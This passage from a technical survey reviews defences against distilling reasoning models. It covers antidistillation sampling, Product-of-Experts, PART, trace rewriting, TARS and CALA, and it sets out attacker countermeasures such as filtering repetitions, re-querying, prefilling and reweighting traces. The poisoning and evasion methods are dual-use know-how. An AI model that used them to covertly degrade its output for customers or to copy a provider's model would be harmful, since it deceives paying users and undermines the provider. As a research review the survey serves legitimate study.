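where θ stands for the proxy's weights, η for the size of a training step, and ℓ for the proxy's loss on a set of held-out problems. The provider would train the proxy for one step on the token x, measure the loss again and take the difference. It would have to repeat this for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, every time the target writes one token.

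Savani and colleagues avoid the repetition by using calculus to estimate the change in the loss. For a small step, it is η times the inner product ⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p(x; θ)⟩. The first vector is the direction in which the proxy's loss rises fastest, and the second is the direction in which training on x moves the weights. This inner product is the same quantity as c_k in gradient redirection, with the direction z now chosen to raise the loss on a particular task.

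An inner product is the same in either order, so it also measures how fast log p(x) changes when the proxy moves in the direction ∇ℓ. A token that becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse at the task is a token that makes the proxy worse when it trains on it. The provider can measure this for all tokens together by shifting the proxy's weights a little both ways:

Δ̂(x) = [ log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ − ε∇ℓ) ] / 2ε.

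Suppose that with ε = 0.01, the value the researchers used, the proxy gives "Hmm" a probability of 6.1% after the shift towards higher loss and 4.1% after the opposite shift. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 0.40, and dividing by 2ε = 0.02 gives the 20 in the table. λ includes the step size η.

The provider computes ∇ℓ once, in advance. After that, each token requires one ordinary pass through the target and two passes through the proxy. Savani and colleagues chose a proxy about half the target's size, so the method roughly doubled the computation. Calculating the inner product exactly gave similar results but made sampling about eight times slower on their hardware.

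The derivation covers one training step on one token in the proxy model. An attacker trains a different model on thousands of complete answers. No theorem extends the derivation to this case, so the evidence that antidistillation sampling works comes from experiments.

### The original experiments

The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and the copy was a Llama model with 3 billion. The proxy was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, so it came from a different family than the copy. Savani and colleagues used problems from GSM8K, MATH, and MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They trained the copy on 70% of the training problems and used the other 30% to calculate ∇ℓ.

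Any change that makes the target model worse may also make its text less useful to a copier. The researchers therefore compared their method with raising the sampling temperature until the target lost as much accuracy as it did under their method.

On GSM8K, poisoning that lowered the target's accuracy from 90% to 89% cut the copy's from 65% to 56%, while a higher temperature did not harm the copy. Kolter (2025), one of the method's developers, reported results for stronger poisoning in a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*. With the target at 80%, the copy reached about 45%, compared with 62% when trained on ordinary text. With the target at around 70%, the copy did no better than it would have without distillation.

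How much the copy loses when the target gives up some accuracy depends heavily on the task. In the researchers' conference slides, when the target gives up 5 points, the copy loses about 10 points on one set of problems, 20 on another and 3 on a third, where the slides note a hard task and academic scale. Frontier providers mostly want to protect their models' abilities on hard tasks, so the last figure may matter most to them.

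Two checks suggest that the estimate of harm, Δ̂, contributes to the damage. When the researchers shuffled the values of Δ̂ among the tokens and flipped signs at random, the target's text was just as noisy but harmed the copy less. During training, the copy's loss also fell on the poisoned text and rose on the held-out problems, so learning the text made the copy worse at the task. Results were broadly similar when all three models came from one family, either Qwen or Llama.

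All these results concern the task the provider chose in advance. A provider selling a general-purpose model would need held-out problems for every skill it wanted to protect.

### What a paying customer reads

A drop from 90% to 80% accuracy doubles the number of wrong answers, which few customers would accept. If accuracy dropped by only one point, customers might not notice the extra wrong answers, but they would still have to read the traces.

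The damage ranges from a few stray words to a trace that is garbled throughout. In one published example, from a setting where the target was 82% accurate, the trace correctly works out that a girl called Betty needs $5 more for a wallet, but then calls her "Stingy Betty" twice and puts the word "beverage" before the second mention. At 71% accuracy, the trace for a question about a painter's sales opens with "XML-Rpc" and several lines of "fiber", followed by an apology that the assistant only handles XML-RPC requests. The worked solution after the trace is correct. At 28% accuracy, the trace is a long mixture of broken English and Chinese characters, but the final answer is still right.

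Libon and colleagues found the same kinds of stray text when they ran the method themselves. In one of their examples, the target correctly calculates that a player missed 110 tennis balls, then drifts into remarks about an unusually warm winter in Wisconsin and repeats the Chinese words for "cricket bat" line after line. Once such a repetition starts, each copy of the phrase makes the next one more likely. The repetition often continues until the reply reaches its maximum length, and a customer who pays by the token is charged for all of it.

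Poisoning can turn a model's reasoning into text no customer would want to read, yet accuracy, the usual measure of usefulness, barely changes because the final answer stays correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this pattern "anti-distillation hacking" and reports answers to English questions switching into another language. A customer who ignores the reasoning trace loses less, but in that case the provider could have hidden the trace instead, without changing the target model's accuracy.

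Kolter told his audience that the method was not yet practical. He also expected that an attacker could get around it by filtering the text afterwards.

### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues tested this expectation. They kept the original target, proxy, copy, training procedure and 5,231 GSM8K prompts, and changed only what the attacker could do. They looked mainly at five poisoning strengths, with λ between 0.055 and 0.107, at which the target still solved at least 70% of the problems.

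| Attacker | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the text as it arrives | 5,231 | At the strongest setting, about 40% lower than from ordinary text, and worse than with no distillation |
| Deletes repeated passages first | 5,231 | Better than with no distillation at all five settings |
| Also asks again after a wrong answer | 10,462 or more | Close to the result from ordinary text at the three weakest settings |
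| Same, with the matched-utility budget | Depends on the setting | Close to the result from ordinary text at the stronger settings |
| Also starts every reply with the word "First" | Up to 20,924 | About 5 points higher again, and at the larger budgets close to the result from ordinary text at all five settings |

An attacker can delete repetitions with a few lines of code. The program shortens any run of five or more identical characters to one, removes lines that repeat the line before, and reduces repeated sequences of up to six tokens to a single occurrence. It makes three passes over the text. The attacker needs no extra queries and doesn't have to know which defence the provider uses.

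More elaborate cleaning had mixed results. The best method tested also had an outside model (GPT-4o mini) mark nonsense tokens for deletion. It reduced the damage until the copy lost about as much accuracy as the target did. The outside model could only delete, so it could not add its own reasoning to the training data. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly. Deleting every token to which the attacker's model assigned a low probability made matters worse, probably because it also removed useful words. In the tennis example, it removed "Therefore" but left most of the passage about Wisconsin.

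An attacker can also give more weight to the traces that teach the copy most, which takes no extra queries either.

With a fixed budget of 5,231 queries, retrying failed prompts means leaving other prompts out, and the copy did no better than if the attacker had asked each prompt once. The gain from retrying came from a larger budget. At the three weakest settings, doubling the number of queries was enough to undo nearly all the damage, so the defence about doubled the number of queries the attacker needed. Under the matched-utility budget, stronger poisoning also allows the attacker more queries, because honest users then need more tries. Libon and colleagues interpolated these results between the budgets they had measured. Their estimate of the honest user's tries leaves out the hardest problems, which the target failed 16 times in a row, so the true budget would be larger.

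Strong enough poisoning does resist retries. At λ = 0.182, the target solved only 67% of the prompts within 16 attempts, and extra queries barely improved the copy. But customers would not use an API that fails a third of school mathematics problems in all 16 attempts.

The attacker in these tests can recognise wrong answers because GSM8K comes with solutions. Someone collecting essays or legal advice would need another way to judge each reply, and so would an honest customer. Deleting repetitions doesn't require knowing whether a reply is correct.

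### Starting the model's reply

Libon and colleagues also tested an API that allows prefilling, and used it to begin every reply with the word "First". In one example, a shopper with a $200 budget buys clothes for $143 and a pair of shoes, and has $16 left. The poisoned target gave the price of the shoes as $129 without the prefill, but reached the correct answer of $41 with it.

The table of next tokens above suggests why one word can matter so much. The nonsense tends to appear at the start of the reasoning and between paragraphs, where the target has many ways to continue. Fixing the first word makes the next tokens easier to predict, so the poisoning term changes the most likely token less often. Measurements of the target's uncertainty during these runs are consistent with this explanation. Libon and colleagues expect any other input that narrows the target's choices to have a similar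 effect.

A provider can block this route by removing the feature. Anthropic did so for Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offered it in 2026. Customers who used the feature to control the format of an answer also lose it.

Libon and colleagues tested one target, one copy and one set of school problems. They did not look for the strongest attack, and they did not try an attacker with fewer queries than prompts, an API that also returns logprobs, or a provider that shortens the poisoned trace before showing it.

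### Further training by reward

In all of these tests, the attacker stops after training on the target's text. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious competitor would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the copy tries problems with known answers many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek described using three rounds of distillation followed by reinforcement learning to develop its R1 model.

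The researchers first tested whether the extra stage helps. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone on seven of eight small models trained on the same questions. On the five models small enough for them to train both ways, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, though on the Qwen models it beat reinforcement learning by only about one point or less.

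They explain the combination by looking at repeated attempts. After distillation, the copy solved more problems at least once in up to 128 tries, but it was unreliable on any single try. Reinforcement learning then made the copy use the successful approaches more often. On this account, a trace is useful if it shows the copy a workable approach, and later training can remove the bad habits that came with it. Poisoned traces might therefore be good enough to train a copy.

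To test this, Javaheri and colleagues distilled a Qwen model with half a billion parameters from a poisoned target with 1.5 billion. They used three strengths of poisoning, which lowered the target's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. These are relative losses, so a target that had solved 80% of the problems would solve 72% after a 10% loss. They repeated the two weaker strengths with a Llama copy of 3 billion parameters and a larger target. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on GSM8K and two harder sets of math problems, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

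| Text used for distillation | Qwen copy, before RL | Qwen copy, after RL | Llama copy, before RL | Llama copy, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Not poisoned | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Poisoned, target loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Poisoned, target loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Poisoned, target loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

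The two weaker strengths of poisoning at first seemed to work against the Qwen copy. When poisoning reduced the target's performance by 30%, the copy scored 7 points lower than one trained on clean text, but reinforcement learning removed that gap. Only the strongest poisoning did lasting damage to the copy. It also made the target useless, so an attacker would have done better not to distil from it.

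However, the Qwen experiment was a weak test of the defence, because after reinforcement learning even clean text had improved the copy's score by only 0.3 points over no distillation. Minerva Math, one of the harder sets, gives a fairer test because distillation did help there. The copy scored 36.9% without distillation, 39.4% with clean text, and 39.3% and 39.2% with the two weaker strengths of poisoning. At those strengths, the attacker kept nearly all of the small 2.5-point benefit.

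The Llama results go the other way. Clean distillation added 3.6 points to the score after reinforcement learning, but the poisoned copies finished 5.6 and 6.5 points behind the clean one, and so behind the copy that had skipped distillation. That last comparison is less certain, because the 24.3% matches a run on easier training questions elsewhere in the paper. Javaheri and colleagues accept that the method can sometimes work, but suspect that the Llama copies did worse simply because they had a worse teacher. They also point out that Qwen models tend to improve under reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the quality of the training, which is partly why they chose Llama for their experiments on summarised reasoning. The title's claim that defences "easily break" is stronger than their evidence on antidistillation sampling, which comes from two copies with opposite results.

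Their case against using the method in a real product is stronger. They think even a 10% loss of performance is too much for a commercial model. Weaker poisoning also had no effect on the Llama copy, even before reinforcement learning. The copy scored 18.4% and 18.7% at the two mildest settings, against 18.5% with clean text. In the original GSM8K result, by contrast, the target lost one point and the copy lost nine. The two studies used different targets and training questions, and neither study explains the difference.

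These accuracy figures also leave out the computation that reinforcement learning requires, which is more than any other part of training a language model after the initial stage. In the form tested here, it works only on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. A competitor copying a model's prose style or medical judgement could not repair the damage in the same way. None of the copies that Javaheri and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning had more than 3 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical. Their attacker also asked each question once and trained on the poisoned text without deleting anything, so nobody has yet measured how much cleaning, repeated questions and reinforcement learning recover together.

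## Treating defence as a game against a selective attacker

Some poisoned reasoning traces are almost as clear as the target's ordinary text, and others are mostly nonsense. An attacker who has collected thousands of them can give the clear ones more weight in training. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game in which the provider chooses what to release and the attacker then chooses what to learn from.

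In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds. A month earlier, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) had borrowed the same idea from research on poisoned training data. That research usually assumes that the victim also has clean data, whereas a distiller gets only what the provider releases. The paper also warns that real distillers will process the text thoroughly before training, and that the provider may not know what kind of model the distillers are training.

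### The rules of the game

The game uses three sets of probabilities over the possible answers y to a prompt x. P_orig belongs to the original model, P_rel describes what the provider releases, and P_train is the mix that the attacker trains on after reweighting the released answers. Each answer also has a value v(x, y), which measures how much it helps the copy. The provider wants the average value of the attacker's mix to be low, and the attacker wants it to be high:

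min over P_rel, max over P_train, of the average of v(x, y) under P_train,

where KL(P_rel ‖ P_orig) ≤ ε and KL(P_train ‖ P_rel) ≤ ρ, averaged over prompts.

The KL divergence measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. The limit ε stands in for the customers' interests by stopping the provider from moving too far from the original model. The limit ρ restricts how selective the attacker can be, since an attacker who trained on only the ten best traces would have too little material.

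### The best reply to a fixed opponent

Allouah and colleagues prove what each side should do if the other side's choice is already fixed:

attacker: P_train ∝ P_rel · e^(η·v)

provider: P_rel ∝ P_orig · e^(−λ·v)

The attacker gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its value, and the provider makes each answer exponentially rarer as its value rises. The number η sets how sharply the attacker's weights grow, and λ sets how sharply the provider's probabilities fall. The limits ρ and ε determine how large η and λ can be. When η = 0, the attacker trains on all answers equally.

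Suppose 20% of the released traces are useful, with a value of 1, and 80% are poisoned, with a value of 0. An attacker with η = 3 counts each useful trace e³, or about 20, times as heavily as a poisoned one. The useful traces then have a combined weight of 0.2 × 20.1 = 4.02 against 0.8 for the poisoned ones, which is 83% of the total. The divergence is

0.834 · ln(0.834 / 0.2) + 0.166 · ln(0.166 / 0.8) ≈ 0.93 nats.

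An attacker allowed 1.61 nats (the logarithm of 5) could ignore the poisoned traces. But being selective reduces the variety of the training material. With η = 3, 5,000 weighted traces are equivalent to about 1,400 equally weighted ones by a standard statistical measure.

The provider's formula works the same way in reverse. If 90% of the original model's traces are useful, a λ of about 3.6 cuts that share to 20%, a shift of 1.36 nats. The attacker's η of 3 then raises it back to 83%. When both sides assign the same values v to traces, the exponents add, and the attacker trains on P_orig · e^((η−λ)·v). An attacker who can select as sharply as the provider suppresses (η = λ) therefore gets back the original mix. In this example, that would take a shift of only 1.15 nats, less than the provider's 1.36.

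### From the formula to a defence

Both sides need to estimate v to use these formulas. One way is to reverse the sign of the harm score from antidistillation sampling, so that it measures how much an answer would help the copy. Allouah and colleagues show that putting this estimate into the provider's formula gives the principle behind antidistillation sampling. The provider has to compute the estimate on a proxy model, but the attacker can compute it on the copy itself and so may judge the traces more accurately.

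Product-of-Experts, the defence that Allouah and colleagues propose, uses a cheaper estimate:

v(x, y) = log P_orig(y | x) − log P_proxy(y | x).

This is large when the target considers an answer much more likely than a small proxy model does. The reasoning is that such answers probably contain something the target can do and a small model cannot yet do. With γ as the strength of the defence, the provider's formula becomes

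P_rel ∝ P_orig^(1−γ) · P_proxy^γ.

The provider therefore raises each of the two models' probabilities to a power, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to sum to one. Doing this for complete answers would be impractical, so the software does it for each token as the target model generates it.

The table gives an invented example with γ = 0.65, the strength used in the main test on school mathematics. For simplicity, each possible next step is a single token.

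| Next step | Target | Proxy | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that the proxy rarely finds | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| The routine next step | 35% | 80% | 73% |
| A mistake | 5% | 15% | 12% |

The shortcut appears a quarter as often, and the routine step usually replaces it. But the customer also gets the mistake more than twice as often, because the small model is more prone to it.

The method needs no gradients because it uses only the probabilities that each model produces in an ordinary pass. It runs the proxy model once per token, while antidistillation sampling runs it twice. Because it needs no held-out problems, a provider could apply it to any subject without deciding which skill to protect, but Allouah and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

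Its notion of value is awkward because the target's advantage over a small model is also the reason customers pay for the target. Javaheri and colleagues make a similar point about defences that leave information out of answers, noting that a researcher who asks for the steps of a proof wants the same steps as an attacker who collects them.

### What selective attackers recovered

Allouah and colleagues used the same target, proxy and copy as the original experiments on antidistillation sampling. They trained two copies on each set of traces. One weighted every trace equally, and the other gave more weight to traces with a higher estimated value. The selective attacker sent no extra queries, did not choose its prompts and did not edit the text.

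The table shows each defence at one strength, chosen to keep the target's accuracy at similar, usable levels. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Problems | Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, equal weights | Copy, selective | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
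| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Against antidistillation sampling, selecting traces raised the copy's accuracy by about 50% on both GSM8K and MATH. Against Product-of-Experts, it raised accuracy by 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. On GSM8K, the selective attacker recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that antidistillation sampling had removed. Selection made almost no difference to copies trained on the undefended target's text, which suggests that it works by avoiding poisoned traces rather than by improving training in general.

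On GSM8K, the remaining protection isn't worth the accuracy the provider gives up. Antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of both the target and the selective copy by 5 points, and Product-of-Experts lowered it by about 6 points for the target and 7 for the copy. Customers notice the loss more because the target made far fewer mistakes to begin with. Under antidistillation sampling, the target's wrong answers increased by 40%, while the selective copy's increased by only 12%.

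The MATH results look better for the provider, since the target lost less than 2 points under either defence and the selective copy lost about 2. But the copy solved only 15% of these problems even after training on ordinary text, so the defences had little copying to prevent. The results also varied widely between runs. With Product-of-Experts, the equally weighted copy scored 9%, with a standard error of almost 3 points, so the gain from selection could partly be chance.

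Which of the two defences ranks higher depends on the attacker. Antidistillation sampling looks clearly stronger on GSM8K if the attacker treats all traces alike. If the attacker is selective, Product-of-Experts does slightly better, but the 2-point difference is about the size of the uncertainty.

Simple filtering worked less well than reweighting. In a separate GSM8K test, Allouah and colleagues threw out every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or the same token more than eight times in a row. This improved the equally weighted copy by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 points against Product-of-Experts. The selective copies, trained on all the traces, were still 15.7 and 12.7 points better than the filtered ones.

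Libon and colleagues gained much more from a simple clean-up, but they deleted only the repeated passages and kept the rest of each trace. Removing whole traces also removes the good reasoning in them.

### Running cost and readability

Product-of-Experts made the target about 1.6 times slower on GSM8K, compared with 2.9 times for antidistillation sampling. A provider with millions of customers would slow down every answer, including the vast majority that nobody uses for copying.

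A smaller proxy would reduce the compute that either defence needs, but the provider cannot swap one in without retuning the defence. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one of 1.5 billion and left the strength of antidistillation sampling unchanged, the target's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. After they roughly halved the strength, the target reached 81.6% and the selective copy 51.7%, almost the same as with the larger proxy.

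Product-of-Experts degraded more gently with the smaller proxy. At the defence's original strength, the target still solved 78% of the problems, a loss of 9 points, while the selective copy reached 53%, a loss of only 4. Because the defence mixes the target with the proxy, a weaker proxy also makes the service weaker.

Allouah and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, grade the traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, ignoring length and style. Traces from Product-of-Experts got high grades more often than those from antidistillation sampling on both sets of problems, and their grades were much closer to those of the undefended target. A human also graded 30 of the traces without knowing which defence had produced each one. The human's grades and the model's differed by 0.4 points on average, and the model's were only slightly higher.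 This agreement supports the ranking, although 30 traces are too few to detect a small bias towards one defence.

The published examples show what the grades mean for a reader. One problem is to find how many seats stay empty on an aeroplane with 12 rows of eight seats if passengers may use only three quarters of them. The Product-of-Experts trace works out 96 seats, 72 passengers and 24 empty seats in four numbered steps. The antidistillation trace restates the question, repeats the word "raid" and drifts into a remark about "Raiders" without solving the problem. In the other examples, the antidistillation traces are correct and readable but longer than the Product-of-Experts traces.

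Product-of-Experts also removes most of the hesitation and double-checking that the undefended target writes, and it sometimes reaches the answer by a different method. One problem gives f(xy) = f(x)/y and f(30) = 20, and asks for f(40). The undefended target first derives a general formula for f. The Product-of-Experts trace sets x = 30 and y = 4/3 and gets 15 immediately. Many customers would probably prefer the shorter version. Customers who read traces to see how the original model reasons would learn less from it, because a second model helped write it.

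### What the proof leaves open

The theorems take the value of each answer as given. They don't show that a mix with a higher average value produces a more accurate copy, whereas Wang and colleagues' *Model Privacy* theorems bound the copy's error for particular learning methods. An average also treats each trace's contribution as independent of the others, but the hundredth trace demonstrating the same trick probably teaches less than the first, and a trace that is useless early in training may help later.

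The limit on the provider is only a rough measure of harm to customers. If the original model is 99% sure of the last digit of an answer, always replacing that digit with a wrong one uses about 4.6 nats of the limit. Rewording a whole long trace can use far more without harming customers, yet it counts as worse for them than the wrong answer under the theorem. Allouah and colleagues therefore measure accuracy and readability separately.

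The attacker in the theorem can only change how much weight each released answer gets. The experiments limit the attacker further because the software compares traces only within each training batch of six, so the attacker cannot shift weight from a bad batch to a good one. If 80% of traces were poisoned, about a quarter of the batches would contain no useful trace.

Allouah and colleagues therefore describe the copying they measured as a lower bound on what a more capable attacker could achieve. The true figure is probably higher, since an attacker can also delete repetitions, ask again after wrong answers and continue training with reinforcement learning. No published test combines these methods with reweighting. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) still describes resistance to attackers who adapt as underexplored.

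Allouah and colleagues also prove that the full game has a solution: some release is the best possible for a provider who expects the attacker to respond optimally. Neither of the defences they tested is that release, because both come from the formula for a fixed opponent. For a single prompt, the provider's best-reply formula can be adapted to an attacker who will select with sharpness η, by replacing v with e^(η·v):

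P_rel ∝ P_orig · exp(−λ · e^(η·v)).

With η = 3, the penalty e^(η·v) is 1 for a trace of value 0, about 4.5 for a value of 0.5 and about 20 for a value of 1. The provider should therefore concentrate on suppressing the most valuable traces, because a selective attacker would pick those. Nobody has yet tested a defence of this form on a language model.

A best defence exists, but it may be a poor one. The proof relies on a continuous quantity always reaching its minimum over a closed and bounded set of choices, so it holds even if ε is zero, when the provider may change nothing and the "optimal" defence is the original model. In the example above, a provider allowed 1.36 nats can at most cut the share of useful traces from 90% to 20%, and an attacker allowed 1.61 nats then trains on the useful ones alone. To leave the attacker with nothing useful, the provider would need 2.3 nats, and its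 customers would receive only poisoned traces.

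## Rewriting reasoning traces, and tests that compare the defences

Antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts both change a trace while the target is writing it, so one bad token can make everything after it worse. A provider can instead edit the trace after the target finishes, so that customers still get the same final answer. The edited explanation may be harder to follow, and researchers have measured that in very different ways.

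### Removing self-talk and putting conclusions first

Ding and colleagues describe a method called PART in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. PART removes "self-talk", such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see", and moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. A trace for the aeroplane problem might read, "Okay, 12 rows of eight, so 96 seats. Hmm, passengers can use three quarters, so 72. That leaves 24." PART would turn it into something like, "24 seats stay empty. The plane has 96 seats, and passengers can use 72."

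The first change rests on how a copy learns. For each token in the trace, the squared size of the training signal at the copy's output is

Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p,

where the pᵢ are the probabilities the copy gives to all possible tokens and p is the one it gives to the token that actually comes next. If the copy is choosing between two tokens and gives the right one 99%, the result is 0.0002. If it gives the right one 10%, the result is 1.62. Unexpected tokens therefore cause most of the learning, and Ding and colleagues found that self-talk words stayed unexpected throughout training. The formula shows that these words cause large updates, but not that the updates are useful.

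The second change relies on the limited amount of computation a language model can do per token. A reader can accept "24" first and check it afterwards, but a copy that learns to write "24" before working out 96 and 72 has to guess.

GPT-4o made the edits in the main experiments. The researchers also trained an editing model with 1.5 billion parameters, which adds about 4% to the computation of a target as large as DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the copies' average scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a programming test and a science test.

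| Copy | Number of traces | Original traces | PART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 17,000 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 |

Every copy lost between 6 and 12 points. Collecting more data did not make up for the loss. The 7B maths model did worse with 114,000 edited traces than with 17,000 original ones, although the two sets came from different collections. An attacker can still get a good copy by training a larger model, since the 32B model trained on edited traces beat the 14B model trained on originals.

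Ding and colleagues used three tests to check how much of each trace survived editing. A text-matching program found 91% of the original fragments in the edited traces, compared with 18% in summaries. A model that compares meanings scored the PART version closest to the original for 90.1% of traces, and the summary closest for 7.3%. Thirty-one people made 124 comparisons, and most found PART traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. None of these tests measured whether readers could follow the reasoning or spot a mistake in it. Removing "Wait, that can't be right" hides from the customer that the model expressed doubt.

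Keeping the content also helps the attacker. Someone with an open reasoning model could apply PART's two steps to that model's traces and train a small model to reverse the steps, much as D-DAE's restorer learns to undo distorted scores. Ding and colleagues did not test this.

### Having a language model obscure the trace

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma and colleagues gave finished traces to a second language model and asked it to make them unhelpful for distillation while keeping the right answer. To find a better instruction, they ran five rounds in which a language model saw how earlier instructions had scored and proposed new ones. They scored each instruction by using it to rewrite 100 traces, training three proxy models on them and measuring how much accuracy the proxies lost.

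In the search for text that teaches models badly, the winning instruction was to write in dense, formal and obscure technical language, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience". Many customers would struggle to read such text.

Rewritten this way, traces were almost as useless to a copier as no traces at all:

| Problems and copy | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
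|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH, Llama 3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH, Qwen 1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

The target's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. However, the target had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter 120 billion, so the rewriter could correct the target's mistakes. A provider that owned the larger model would sell that one instead. Tests with models of equal size are a better guide to what a provider could achieve, and they still showed large protection. When both models had 7 billion parameters, the target scored 88.1% and the Llama copy 30.2%. When both had 120 billion, the target kept its accuracy (93.3%, against 93.5% before) and the copy's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. The drawback is that a second model has to rewrite the whole trace.

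Obscure language alone doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers asked the target to use that language from the start, the copy stayed within 3% of its normal accuracy. They conclude that the rewriter has to start with good reasoning and then damage it, but they don't identify what it damages.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, graded the readability of 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5, based on coherence, naturalness and ease of reading. The original traces averaged 4.01 and the rewritten ones 3.83. Traces from antidistillation sampling averaged 2.71, and those from DOGe, a method that retrains the target's last layer, averaged 2.40. But a language model reads technical jargon easily, and no human readers took part. The score is therefore weak evidence of how readable the rewritten traces are to the non-specialists whom the instruction was designed to confuse.

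Ma and colleagues tested two ways an attacker might repair the traces, and both made the copy worse. One reworded the traces with Parrot, a 2021 paraphrasing tool, which broke up their remaining structure. The other gave more weight to the most informative steps. The researchers did not test using a strong language model to turn the jargon back into plain steps, the obvious approach for a well-funded attacker.

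### Why it matters if an attacker can recognise altered traces

An attacker who can recognise damaged traces can discard them, repair them or ask again, as Libon and colleagues' attackers did. Discarding them helps only if the provider leaves some traces undamaged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore proposes that the provider harm the copy as much as possible while keeping the released text statistically close to ordinary text, so that the damage is hard to detect.

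At a fairly strong setting on MATH, 59.5% of the traces produced with antidistillation sampling were mostly repetition or contained a long run of a single token, compared with 1.0% of ordinary traces.

The method proposed in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, TARS, deletes whole sentences instead. It looks for "thought anchors", the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace:

1. The provider finds the attention heads (the parts of the target that decide which earlier text to draw on) that keep returning to a few sentences.
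2. It scores each sentence by how much attention it gets through those heads from text several sentences later.
3. It sorts the sentences by type, using keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively".
4. It deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks, and taking the highest-scoring sentences of each type first. It never deletes the statement of the problem or the final answer.

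As k rose, the copies got worse on GSM8K, and two of the three got worse on MATH. The third, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, had learned little even from ordinary traces. Deleting random sentences did much less harm. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, TARS didn't hurt the copies. The researchers expect it to fail wherever traces contain few sentences of the types it targets.

Another test used an attacker who asks each MATH question four times and keeps one answer. In the first version, the attacker keeps the longest correct answer. In the second, the attacker chooses the length to suit the defence and deletes repetitions.

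| Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, no selection | Copy, longest answer | Copy, tailored selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARS, 10 sentences deleted | 55.6% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 9.0% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 36.6% | 7.9% | 11.0% | 10.5% |

Selecting answers didn't help against TARS, because every answer is missing its key sentences. It did help against antidistillation sampling, but the best copy was still about a point worse than the best one trained on TARS traces. TARS is the steadier defence and hurts customers much less, but it wasn't the stronger one in this test. Each copy comes from a single training run, so a one-point gap means little.

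Whether TARS is hard to detect depends on the measure. Its traces are closer to the originals in wording and meaning than those from antidistillation sampling, but an attacker without the originals can't check this. An attacker can measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to another language model. With ten deletions, TARS raised perplexity by 46% on MATH and made it two and a half times as high on GSM8K, whereas antidistillation sampling raised it by at most 7% on MATH and lowered it on GSM8K. A perplexity filter may therefore catch TARS, while a repetition filter catches antidistillation sampling.

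Deletions damage short traces most. Qwen3 8B graded the traces from 1 to 5 on how usable they were as examples of good reasoning. On GSM8K, the grade fell from 4.89 to 4.68 with five deletions, 3.12 with ten and 1.73 with fifteen.

The paper also proves a limit on detectability. If k separate passages are missing, the KL divergence between the edited and ordinary text is at most

k · m · ln(1/γ),

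where m is how many earlier tokens the model's next choice depends on and γ is the smallest probability it gives any token. When the choice of deletions depends on the trace, as it does in TARS, the bound gains another term for how much the deletions reveal about the text. The proof supports deleting as little as possible, but the limit is far too loose to show that an attacker can't spot the edits. With k = 10, m = 1,000 and γ = 0.001, it is about 69,000 nats, and 10 nats would already allow almost perfect detection.

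### Training the target to write less useful traces

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* describes CALA, which changes the target instead of editing its text. The provider freezes the target and trains a small extra component, an adapter, that adds a correction to each logit:

new logits = original logits + δ · correction.

The provider can set δ anywhere from 0 (no defence) to 1 without retraining.

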